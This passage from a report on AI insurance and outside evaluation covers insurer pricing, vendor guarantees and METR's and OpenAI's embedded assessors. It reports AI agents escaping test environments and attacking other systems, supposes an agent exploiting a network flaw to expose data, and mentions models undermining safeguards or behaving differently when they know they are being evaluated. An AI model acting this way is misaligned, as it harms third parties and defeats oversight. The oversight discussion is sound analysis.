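Singh and colleagues prove that the estimate is conservative, meaning that its average over all the samples the insurer might have drawn is no lower than the true failure probability. The proof does not assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. But the estimate from a single sample can still be too low. If the true rate is 3%, the usual margin of error on 1,000 batteries is about 1.1 percentage points, so the insurer could see a rate of 2% and charge a third too little.

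The customer may also use the model in conditions that differ from the test. Suppose 80% of the test batteries ran in mild weather, where 1% of estimates fail, and 20% in the cold, where 6% fail. The overall failure rate is 2%, but a bus company whose batteries spend half their time in the cold should expect 3.5% of estimates to fail. The method corrects for this by giving the cold batteries more weight, provided the test included some. It cannot correct for a new battery chemistry that changes what the same voltage readings mean. Prosiegel calls the change in weather "covariate shift" and the change in chemistry "concept drift", and lists both among the risks to a model's performance.

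Models that choose between categories, such as fraud or no fraud, need a different calculation. They usually produce a confidence score with each answer, but the score may be too high or too low. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares an approach closer to the one for batteries with ways of correcting these scores. The team included staff from Munich Re and its subsidiary, the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler.

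### From a probability to a price

Michael Berger, who led Munich Re's AI insurance team, told Computer Weekly that the team's pricing borrows from reinsurance (*Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*). A reinsurer expects a certain level of claims from an insurer's policies and covers the risk of higher claims. Munich Re likewise expects a model to make some prediction errors and covers the excess. The premium is higher for a less robust model.

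One of the best-documented customers is TWAICE, a German company whose software estimates battery health, so that its users don't have to take a battery out of the vehicle to test it. In *Guaranteed performance or your money back!*, TWAICE promises that if an estimate is off by more than 2%, the customer receives eight times what it paid TWAICE. Great Lakes Insurance, a Munich Re subsidiary, has backed the guarantee since late 2022, and TWAICE says that Munich Re thoroughly evaluated the software first. A note accompanying Berger's explanation in Carrier Management (2022) gives the payout as eight times the price of the battery, which would be far more, but TWAICE's own wording is the better guide.

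TWAICE does not publish its premium, but the guarantee's terms show how strongly its cost depends on the failure probability. Suppose a customer pays €100 a year for each battery. The guarantee then pays €800 for each failure, so every percentage point of failure probability adds €8 a year to the expected payments per battery. At 3.1%, expected payments are about €25, a quarter of TWAICE's fee, before the insurer adds anything for expenses or profit. The guarantee makes commercial sense only if the software rarely fails or customers rarely notice its failures.

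Customers may well not notice when an estimate is wrong, because proving it requires measuring the battery's true condition, which is the expense the software is meant to avoid. Claims will therefore probably be less common than failures, which makes the guarantee cheaper to insure and less useful than it looks.

The contract also has to say how payouts work for a fleet. If one bad estimate among 100 buses triggered a payout of eight times the whole fleet's fee, a 1% failure probability per bus would mean a 63% chance of a payout each year. Paying for each bus separately avoids this. The guarantee can also depend on the customer's data. In a presentation on energy storage, TWAICE (2023) listed the readings it needed "for guaranteed accuracy", ideally including current and voltage every two seconds. A customer with older sensors should check that the guarantee applies.

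Other aiSure customers promise different things. The terms below come from BforeAI's *PreCrime Guarantee One Pager* (2025), Vigilance Security Magazine's *Deep Learning accuracy delivers industry's First False Positive Prevention warranty* and Munich Re's *aiSure*.

| Vendor | What triggers payment | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| BforeAI, which predicts online attacks | An attack succeeds because the product failed | Its losses, up to ten times its contract |
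| Deep Instinct, which blocks malicious software | A ransomware attack, or false alarms above 0.1% | Up to £2 million, but not the ransom itself |
| Barkr, which values luxury goods used as loan collateral | The valuation is wrong | The difference in value |

The insurance for MKIII, a loan-software company whose model Armilla also tested and guaranteed, shows how hard it can be to define an error. The model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on over 5 million loan records, according to Munich Re's *Case Study*. Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?* reports that the insurance pays for "excess errors", meaning defaults above the model's prediction that are caused by its own mistakes and not by interest rates or a weak economy. But Munich Re's product page says its cover includes "shifts in borrower behavior", which a weak economy can also cause.

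Suppose the model predicts 100 defaults among 5,000 loans and 150 default. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large, but the figures do not show whether the cause was a faulty model or rising unemployment. Comparing the loans with similar ones at lenders that did not use MKIII would help separate the two. The policy should specify this comparison in advance, because a dispute is most likely in a recession, when the lender most needs the money.

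### What changes when the tester bears the loss

In the earlier example, a managing general agent (MGA) earned $7,500 by accepting a customer with a $50,000 premium and expected claims of $120,000. If Munich Re accepts that customer directly, it loses $70,000 on average, so it has no reason to want a test that understates the risk. However, its underwriters may be under pressure to grow the business and may have changed jobs by the time claims arrive.

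Insurers need accurate test results, but they can cover models that perform poorly. Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* says that its technical review ensures that "only reliable products obtain coverage". But Michael von Gablenz, who now leads the team, told the Financial Times that it was comfortable with error rates "from very low to high", which the premium would reflect. These statements are consistent if "reliable" means predictable. An insurer can make money on a model that it expects to fail 10% of the time, as long as the model doesn't turn out to fail 20% of the time. So a buyer who hears that Munich Re backs a product learns that a company with money at stake measured its performance, but not how well it performed. Von Gablenz calls the premium a form of "soft regulation". The premium puts pressure on the vendor, but the buyer normally never sees it.

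An insurer's conditions may do more good than its payouts. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) models companies that use AI to sort cases into two groups and must decide how cautious the AI should be. For a company whose AI was already well calibrated, basic insurance was worth 7–8% of its tail risk, a measure of its losses in the worst cases. For badly calibrated companies, the benefit reached 105% in one setting, because insurance forced them to recalibrate and reduced the capital they had to hold. These results come from a mathematical model, not from data on actual policyholders.

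Munich Re still depends on its customers for information, and a vendor could leave a bad month out of its data. Berger says the process requires customers' co-operation and transparency. Generative AI is harder to assess because there is often no single right answer to compare with the output. Munich Re wants to assess a generative system on one specified task, with clear limits on what users can ask and a clear definition of a hallucination. A start-up whose agent answers questions, changes accounts and issues refunds might need a separate measure for each task.

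If a system is built on someone else's model, Munich Re can also pause the cover, change the performance threshold or raise the fee when it expects or detects a significant decline in that model. This protects Munich Re from a fault that affects many customers at once, but it makes the guarantee less dependable for each of them. If the start-up's supplier releases a faulty update on Monday and Munich Re pauses the guarantee on Tuesday, the bank bears the cost of Wednesday's refunds.

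Some insurers buy this expertise instead of building it. In February 2026, the specialist insurer Mosaic began offering AI vendors cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Mosaic underwrites and sells the policies, and Munich Re's aiSure supplies the technical basis. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* says the policy pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target. Customers have reason to ask how the two companies divide losses, because Munich Re's incentive to assess each system carefully depends on its share.

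### Testudo prices from lawsuits

Testudo, the Lloyd's coverholder that insures companies using other firms' generative AI, instead collects and analyses American lawsuits to see which uses of AI lead to claims. George Lewin-Smith, its chief executive, told Ross (2026) that Testudo could quote a price within an hour based on "high-level factors" about the customer's business, its use of AI and the company that supplies its model. He did not mention testing the customer's system, and an hour would leave little time for it.

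Testudo does not bear the losses itself either. It started in January 2026 with limits of up to $8.5 million, and Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE* reports that adding Atrium and QBE raised the limit to $9.25 million per customer. Apollo, another Lloyd's insurer, was already on the panel. All three rely on Testudo's reading of the lawsuits. The policy covers only claims by outsiders, so it would not repay the bank's $600,000 either.

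Lawsuits are a sensible place to start for this kind of policy because they show what people sue over and roughly how much they win, which laboratory tests cannot. Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025) cites Testudo's figure of about $4 million for the median settled AI lawsuit. If that is representative, the limit would cover two such claims but not three.

The trend is harder to use because one busy month can change it so much. Testudo found that generative AI lawsuits rose by 23% in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but by 81% over the first four months. If the 2024 cases were spread evenly over those months, April 2025 had about three and a half times as many filings as April 2024.

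Testudo reported that lawsuits over AI grew by 137% in a year. To set a price, an insurer also needs to know how many companies were using the technology. If that number doubled over the same period, any one company's chance of being sued rose by only about 19%. Insurers also can't learn much from lawsuits about how their customers differ. Two retailers with the same chatbot supplier could receive similar quotes even if one checks every unusual answer and the other checks none.

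### Google Cloud brings the customers

Google makes it easier for insurers to find and assess customers. It started its Risk Protection Program in 2021 with Munich Re and Allianz (2021). In 2025 it added the cyber insurers Beazley and Chubb and announced cover for AI. *Expanding our Risk Protection Program with new insurance partners and AI coverage* (Hansen and Shokrai, 2025) describes a Google tool that checks how a company has set up its systems on Google's cloud, compares the setup with published security benchmarks and suggests improvements. The company can then send the tool's report to an insurer, which uses it to set a price. Beazley lets some customers replace the usual application form with a one-page statement.

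The insurers issue the policies and bear the losses. The programme gives customers a reason to stay on Google's cloud and gives the insurers applications that already include data. A scan is also harder to falsify than a questionnaire because it checks the actual settings. But customers know what the scan checks, which encourages them to fix those settings and perhaps neglect others. Etsy's security chief praised the programme partly because he could see which data the underwriters would use and prepare for their questions.

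The scan measures cloud security and is little help in judging whether an AI agent makes good decisions. It might detect that the bank had left customer records open to the internet, but an agent can still refund the wrong people even if it is perfectly configured. The AI cover also applies only to Google-related AI systems, so a company with agents on several clouds would need other insurance for the rest.

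### Cyber insurers revise their policies for AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policies as a result. A typical cyber policy pays after a security event, such as an employee's unauthorised access to customer data, but an agent can cause the same damage with access that its owner gave it. For example, an agent asked to repair weaknesses in a company's network might exploit one and expose private data.

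Most insurers were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it would continue to pay if AI led to a conventional cyber incident, calling AI a "risk amplifier". Beazley said customers wanted AI included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover. *Chatbots Can Go Awry* (Weldon, 2025) describes how AXA XL had earlier extended its cyber policy to some generative AI risks, including breaches of the EU's AI Act.

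Cyber insurers could take business from the specialists by adding AI coverage to their policies. The cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, and a company that already has a policy would rather extend it than buy another. Karthik Ramakrishnan of Armilla concedes that cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some losses caused by AI agents, but says the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no misuse of passwords. Similarly, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, the two companies' policy complements cyber and technology E&O insurance, which continue to cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment.

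The answer is convincing for a system that works worse than promised. The bank's agent granted the refunds without any break-in, and a Verisk executive told Reuters that some insurers might decide that cyber policies don't cover costly decisions by an agent working as designed. The answer is less convincing for leaked data, which a cyber insurer could cover by changing a few words in its policy. The industry was also discussing exclusions for failures that hit many companies through one AI model, and PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that insurers were moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies. Those limits would leave specialist insurers a market, but much of it would be losses that they may not want to cover either.

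QBE and Munich Re are each involved in both AI insurance and cyber insurance. QBE, for example, backs Testudo and sells its own cyber policies. Unlike a firm that sells only AI insurance, these insurers can wait to see which product customers prefer.

### Questionnaires, lawsuits and tests compared

Each way of assessing a customer has its own blind spots.

| Method | Cost and speed | What it misses |
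|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Cheap, and can take minutes | Wrong answers, and faults the customer does not know about |
| Claims or litigation data | Costly to assemble but cheap for each customer. Testudo quotes within an hour | New kinds of failure, mistakes nobody claimed for, and differences between similar customers |
| Direct testing | Armilla charged $10,000 to $20,000 per assessment in 2024. An AIUC-1 certificate typically takes four to eight weeks | Situations the testers did not try, later changes, and how much each mistake will cost |

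All three could have missed the bank's loss. On a questionnaire, the start-up could truthfully say that a person approves large refunds, and the insurer might not ask about thousands of small ones. Lawsuits would give little warning, because customers who receive money by mistake don't sue. A test might miss the phrase that somebody later posts online. An insurer could do better by asking on the form about a daily limit on refunds, then testing whether the limit works.

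How much checking an insurer can afford depends largely on the premium. A $15,000 test would use up all of a $15,000 premium, but only 7.5% of a $200,000 premium. For small customers, the insurer could test a widely used product once and then ask each company how it has set the product up. This spreads the cost of the test across those customers' policies, but any mistake in the test would also affect all of them.

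## Evaluators that test without giving a guarantee

METR, a California nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, collects no premiums and charges AI companies no fees. Donors pay for its work. METR has not promised to compensate anyone if it concludes that a model poses little risk and the model then causes a disaster.

METR studies whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could lose control of the AI systems they build, which is a different problem from the bank's. The start-up that sold the bank its refund agent may rent its model from one of these companies, but the bank would not learn from METR's work whether the agent follows refund rules.

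### METR's donors and finances

METR's tax filing for 2024, the latest in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of it and investment income the rest, so METR earned nothing from selling services. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough to cover about eight months of spending at that rate.

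One year's revenue is a poor guide to the next, because large grants arrive irregularly. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding for METR and the research institute RAND through a donors' initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's share was reportedly about $17 million. METR has since grown, and in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) it credits donors with making new hiring possible, so its spending is probably now well above its 2024 level.

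Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to METR. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office under contract. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now turns down donations from employees of the leading developers. In an earlier forum post, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

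METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, in an amount it calls "significant" but gives no dollar value for. It uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew this support, METR would have to buy the same computing at commercial rates or do less. METR also competes with AI companies for staff. It paid nobody named in its 2024 filing more than about $244,000, far less than a leading AI company can offer an experienced researcher. An evaluator who hopes to work at one of those companies later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever funds the evaluation.

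Donors can create a bias too. Some support METR because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they might be more impressed by alarming results. METR's recent conclusions don't neatly match what either these donors or Anthropic would want to hear. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

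### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR reached that conclusion with far more access than outside testers usually get. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

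On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since rivals would read the report closely.

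METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it. This matters because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Redaction had been a smaller problem in an exercise in February and March, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

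A month before the arrangement was announced, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

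The point about revocation is harder to answer, because no law obliges Anthropic to let METR stay, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but it could honour that pledge by working with a different evaluator. METR's main protection is publicity. Expelling it after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, but gradually reducing its access would attract less attention.

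Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, apart from the free computing it receives. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic also names as an evaluator, fits them less well. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, so Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt the models it evaluates. It has other income, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

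### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The terms below come from the assessors' announcements and from OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

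| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining the inside of models | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
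| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce and its staff accept no payment, while OpenAI covers computing, devices and temporary workspace. METR's policy also rules out payment. Apollo and Goodfire may be paid. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company offers all outside assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. An assessor paid the same fee whatever it finds still has an incentive to seek the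 next contract, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

The assessors also have different business interests. Transluce develops Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do, and Apollo offers a product called Watcher. Inside knowledge of OpenAI could help them improve or advertise these products, so both have a reason to want continued access even without a fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI may benefit a good deal from that work, but an outsider should not treat it as an independent opinion on OpenAI. Goodfire seems to value remaining a separate company, since it reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

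OpenAI has considerable control over what the public will learn. It approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on any requests for more access, and can review the report before publication and ask for redactions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only for released models. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will see the internal model's results, but the public won't, even if that model behaves worst. Transluce can, however, publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

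A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement.

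OpenAI can also gain time because its September principles for assessors include a period to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a period is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's tests are inadequate, because attackers may have little to exploit and the delay could last until after the next model is on sale.

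In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint might reasonably stay silent. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

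In its summary of its terms, Transluce doesn't mention early termination by either side. OpenAI hardly needs such a right, because the pilots end on their own within months. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI can offer less access next time. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure on an evaluator, but it still needs access to unreleased models, which only the company it is assessing can supply.

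### What accountants and certifiers sign

Commercial assurance firms charge their clients openly, and most of their work concerns ordinary business systems. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, sells assurance on AI. Accountants usually write such reports under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, which offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to conclude that, for example, the start-up's controls over refunds operated effectively. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the controls were ineffective. A bank that receives a limited-assurance report should therefore do more checking itself.

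The accountant normally owes its duties to the client that ordered the report. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who relied on the company's accounts when buying shares. Accountants reinforce this by stating in the report that they accept no responsibility to anyone else. An engagement letter usually caps what even the client can recover. If the bank asks for a copy, the accountant may first require it to sign a letter agreeing not to sue.

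BSI checks an organisation's AI management against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate rather than an opinion. It also tests and certifies products in other fields. Its client is the certified company, so a certificate on the start-up's website doesn't give the bank a contract with BSI. Certification bodies also commonly cap their liability and leave the client responsible for its own products.

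Such terms do not always protect a certifier from claims by people who were physically harmed. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that secretly used industrial silicone. PIP went into liquidation in 2010. TÜV had never guaranteed the implants and said PIP had deceived it, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent, which opened the way to compensation for many of the women. German courts rejected similar claims. An evaluator that gives no guarantee may therefore still have to compensate people who were harmed, though they must prove negligence and the result can depend on the country.

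Specialist testing firms often work under terms that favour the developer. In the contract extracts in OpenAI's 2025 account, the assessor (the "Supplier") needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research, and both its work product and the terms of the agreement are OpenAI's confidential information. Irregular, a security company, published its assessment of GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it. Under the contract terms, a bank could not simply ask the tester for an unpublished result, even if the bank's own agent used the model.

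Prices are seldom public because firms usually quote for each job. Certification bodies generally charge by the auditor's day, so the price depends heavily on the number of sites and staff. At an illustrative £1,200 a day, a ten-day audit would cost £12,000, and the client would also pay for annual checks. The £12,000 fee is close to what Armilla charged for assessing one model in 2024, but the auditor might spend all ten days on the organisation's procedures without testing its AI.

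Far more people work in commercial assurance than in evaluating the most advanced models. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, the British government's 2024 survey of the market, estimated that the market employed about 12,500 people and included only 84 companies that specialised in AI assurance. The market's £1 billion of added value is about £80,000 per worker, which is ordinary for professional services and suggests that clients were paying normal commercial rates. In 2025 the government announced an £11 million fund to develop new assurance methods, which suggests that it did not expect clients to pay for all the research the field needs.

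### Why METR does not insure Anthropic

METR's small size is not the main obstacle to offering a guarantee. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered barely a tenth of AIUC's advertised $50 million limit, but AIUC cannot pay a claim that large either, so it found insurers. METR could in principle do the same.

Pricing a guarantee is a larger obstacle. Suppose a loss of control at an AI company would cause $100 billion of damage. An insurer should expect to pay $100 million a year if the annual chance is one in 1,000, but $1 million if it is one in 100,000. Tests cannot easily distinguish the two. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 trials. Reaching the same confidence for one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure, and the tester would still have to convert the rate per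 trial into an annual chance. The trials would also have to resemble real use. Earlier work by Apollo Research with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour, so good test results could be misleading.

Insurers have no claims record to correct the estimate, and too few companies build such models to spread the risk. If five developers each paid premiums of $50 million a year, an insurer would need 400 years to collect $100 billion. The largest disasters would also leave the insurer, its customers and the courts unable to settle claims.

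Insurance would also make METR less useful as an independent evaluator, because METR investigates incidents and compares competing companies. If it earned a commission on Anthropic's policy, it would have an interest in whether Anthropic bought more cover, and after an accident it might have to decide whether the policy applied. It would also come closer to the financial dependence that Anthropic's own criteria warn against. Contracts are another, more practical obstacle, since OpenAI's 2025 extracts let a supplier reuse its results for research only if the use is not commercial. A tester bound by those terms would need OpenAI's permission to use its results to set a premium.

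A serious argument against testing without a guarantee is that an evaluator with no money at stake can call a risk "low" without saying whether it means one in 100 or one in a million. Having to price the risk would force it to choose a number. Trout's example of the nuclear insurers is encouraging, since they got the frequency of rare accidents roughly right. Trout also expects insurance to help most with the kind of catastrophes METR worries about.

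That argument supports insuring AI developers, but the insurer need not be METR. In the United States, private insurers cover only the first part of the damage from a nuclear accident, and the law makes reactor owners share the next layer. An AI insurer could likewise cover only the first losses, up to a limit, and use METR's findings to set its premiums, much as fire insurers relied on Underwriters Laboratories. It would want to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A developer might show an insurer, under a confidentiality agreement, evidence it would not show its rivals, and the insurer's willingness to offer cover would then give the public a little information about what was redacted.

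### Laws that would make developers buy tests

Donations are enough for a few evaluations a year, but they would be stretched if every leading developer needed a permanent team. Teams of 30 evaluators for each of five developers, at $400,000 a person including overheads, would cost $60 million a year, about seven times what METR spent in 2024. Governments could create a paid market of that size by making outside testing compulsory.

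A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models asks signatories to use qualified outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find an evaluator. In November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed American legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies. NPR reported that METR's findings about Anthropic had also prompted calls to regulate the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

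METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, so it could not collect the new fees under its current policy. Consultancies and accounting firms could accept the fees, and they would welcome the work and could hire quickly. But developers would then choose and pay their own examiners, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial there. A law could instead require every developer to pay a levy and let a public body assign the evaluators. METR might then be able to take part without changing the principle behind its policy.

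Bank supervision, the comparison Amodei uses, shows that the levy needs careful design. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines America's national banks, is funded mostly by fees from those banks. The banks don't pick individual examiners, but some could change regulators by changing their legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide came close to collapse within months, and Congress later abolished that office. Developers free to choose among several approved evaluators could also switch to a more lenient one, which would give evaluators that depend on fees a reason to be lenient.

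## How much the insurers behind these products could pay

Customers of Armilla, AIUC and Testudo need to know whether the insurers behind these products could pay their claims. The question doesn't arise for METR, which doesn't promise to pay anyone. Armilla advertises a limit of $25 million, AIUC $50 million and Testudo $9.25 million. These limits are the most that one customer can collect. They don't show how much the insurers could pay if one AI model failed and 40 customers claimed in the same month.

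### The layers of money behind a policy

| Layer | What it does | What the AI programmes disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and aggregate limit | Cap what one customer can collect, per claim and per year | The highest limit on offer |
| Capacity granted to the agent | Caps the premiums or the total limits that the agent may sell | No total |
| Insurer's capital | Pays claims once premiums have run out | Armilla and Testudo name their insurers. AIUC does not |
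| Reinsurance | Repays the insurer for part of its claims | No terms for the liability policies |
| Lloyd's Central Fund | May pay if a member of Lloyd's cannot | Lloyd's publishes its size, but the whole market shares it |

The most useful figure for a customer would be the capacity that insurers have granted to the agent (the coverholder). AgentInsured's *The Lloyd's Market and AI Liability*, a guide on a commercial site, explains that a coverholder's agreement with its insurers sets one maximum for each customer and another for the whole programme. Two programmes could both advertise $25 million per customer while one had $1 billion of total capacity and the other had $100 million, enough for only four policies at the full limit.

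This capacity normally restricts what the agent may sell, without reducing what the insurer owes on policies already sold. Once the agent has issued a valid policy, the insurer must pay claims up to the policy's limit, even if they far exceed what the programme has earned.

Large insurers could pay an $80 million loss. Munich Re had more than €30 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2024, and such a loss would use up about 0.25% of it. But none of this capital is reserved for AI claims. It also backs the insurer's policies on ships, factories and hurricanes, and its older policies that cover AI without mentioning it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in those older policies. A serious model failure could therefore cost an insurer much more than it would pay under its AI programme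 alone.

AgentInsured reports that Chaucer's main Lloyd's syndicate has a capacity of more than £2 billion for 2025. A syndicate's capacity is the total premium it may accept in a year across all its business, not a fund for paying claims. AI accounts for an undisclosed part of that capacity.

Lloyd's pays claims first from premiums that each syndicate holds in trust, then from money that the syndicate's members have deposited. Each member owes only its own share, so if one of the members behind a Testudo policy could not pay, the others would not have to make up the difference. The Central Fund, which holds a few billion pounds, exists to cover such shortfalls. However, the Council of Lloyd's decides whether to use it, and a disaster large enough to bankrupt members would probably lead to many other requests for money from the fund.

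### One failure and 400 policies

Suppose an insurer covers 400 companies through one agent. Each company has a 1% chance of a claim in any year, and every claim costs $2 million. The insurer should expect four claims a year, totaling $8 million. To reach a loss ratio of 60%, it has to charge about $13.3 million in total ($8 million ÷ 0.6), or roughly $33,000 per company.

If the claims are independent, the insurer can manage the variation in total claims from year to year. The standard deviation of the annual total is $2 million × √(400 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $4 million. Claims would exceed premiums in about one year in nine, and would reach $24 million less than once in a thousand years.

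Now suppose many of these companies use the same AI model, and its supplier releases a faulty update. If the fault leads to claims from 10% of the 400 companies, the insurer owes $80 million, or six years of premiums. If claims were independent, a year this bad would almost never happen. The insurer could have a decade of good results without learning anything about this risk.

Selling more policies doesn't help:

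| | 400 policies | 1,600 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $8 million | $32 million |
| Premiums at a 60% loss ratio | $13.3 million | $53.3 million |
| Standard deviation, if claims are independent | $4 million | $8 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of expected claims | 50% | 25% |
| Claims if a shared failure hits 10% of customers | $80 million | $320 million |
| Years of premiums needed to pay them | 6 | 6 |

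Quadrupling the number of policies halves the uncertainty from independent claims, relative to their expected cost, but it also quadruples the loss from a failure shared across the policies.

The possibility of such a failure also makes the insurance more expensive. If the chance of one is 1% a year, its expected cost is $800,000 a year, a tenth of the ordinary claims. But to be sure of paying, the insurer needs $80 million. It has about $9 million left from premiums after paying 30% in commissions, as in the earlier example, so it must have another $71 million available. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds $5.7 million a year, seven times the expected cost of the failure. Including both costs would raise premiums by more than half.

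A large insurer can charge less because the same $71 million can also back its hurricane policies, since a hurricane and a faulty AI model are unlikely to cause huge losses in the same year. This is a good reason for AI programmes to rely on big general insurers instead of raising their own capital.

The 10% figure is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher or lower. Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. If the three split 80% of deployments equally, about 107 of the 400 companies would use each supplier's models. Forty claims would then come from 37% of one supplier's users. If all 107 claimed, the insurer would owe about $213 million. But some users would notice the fault quickly, and some would have checks that stopped it from doing damage.

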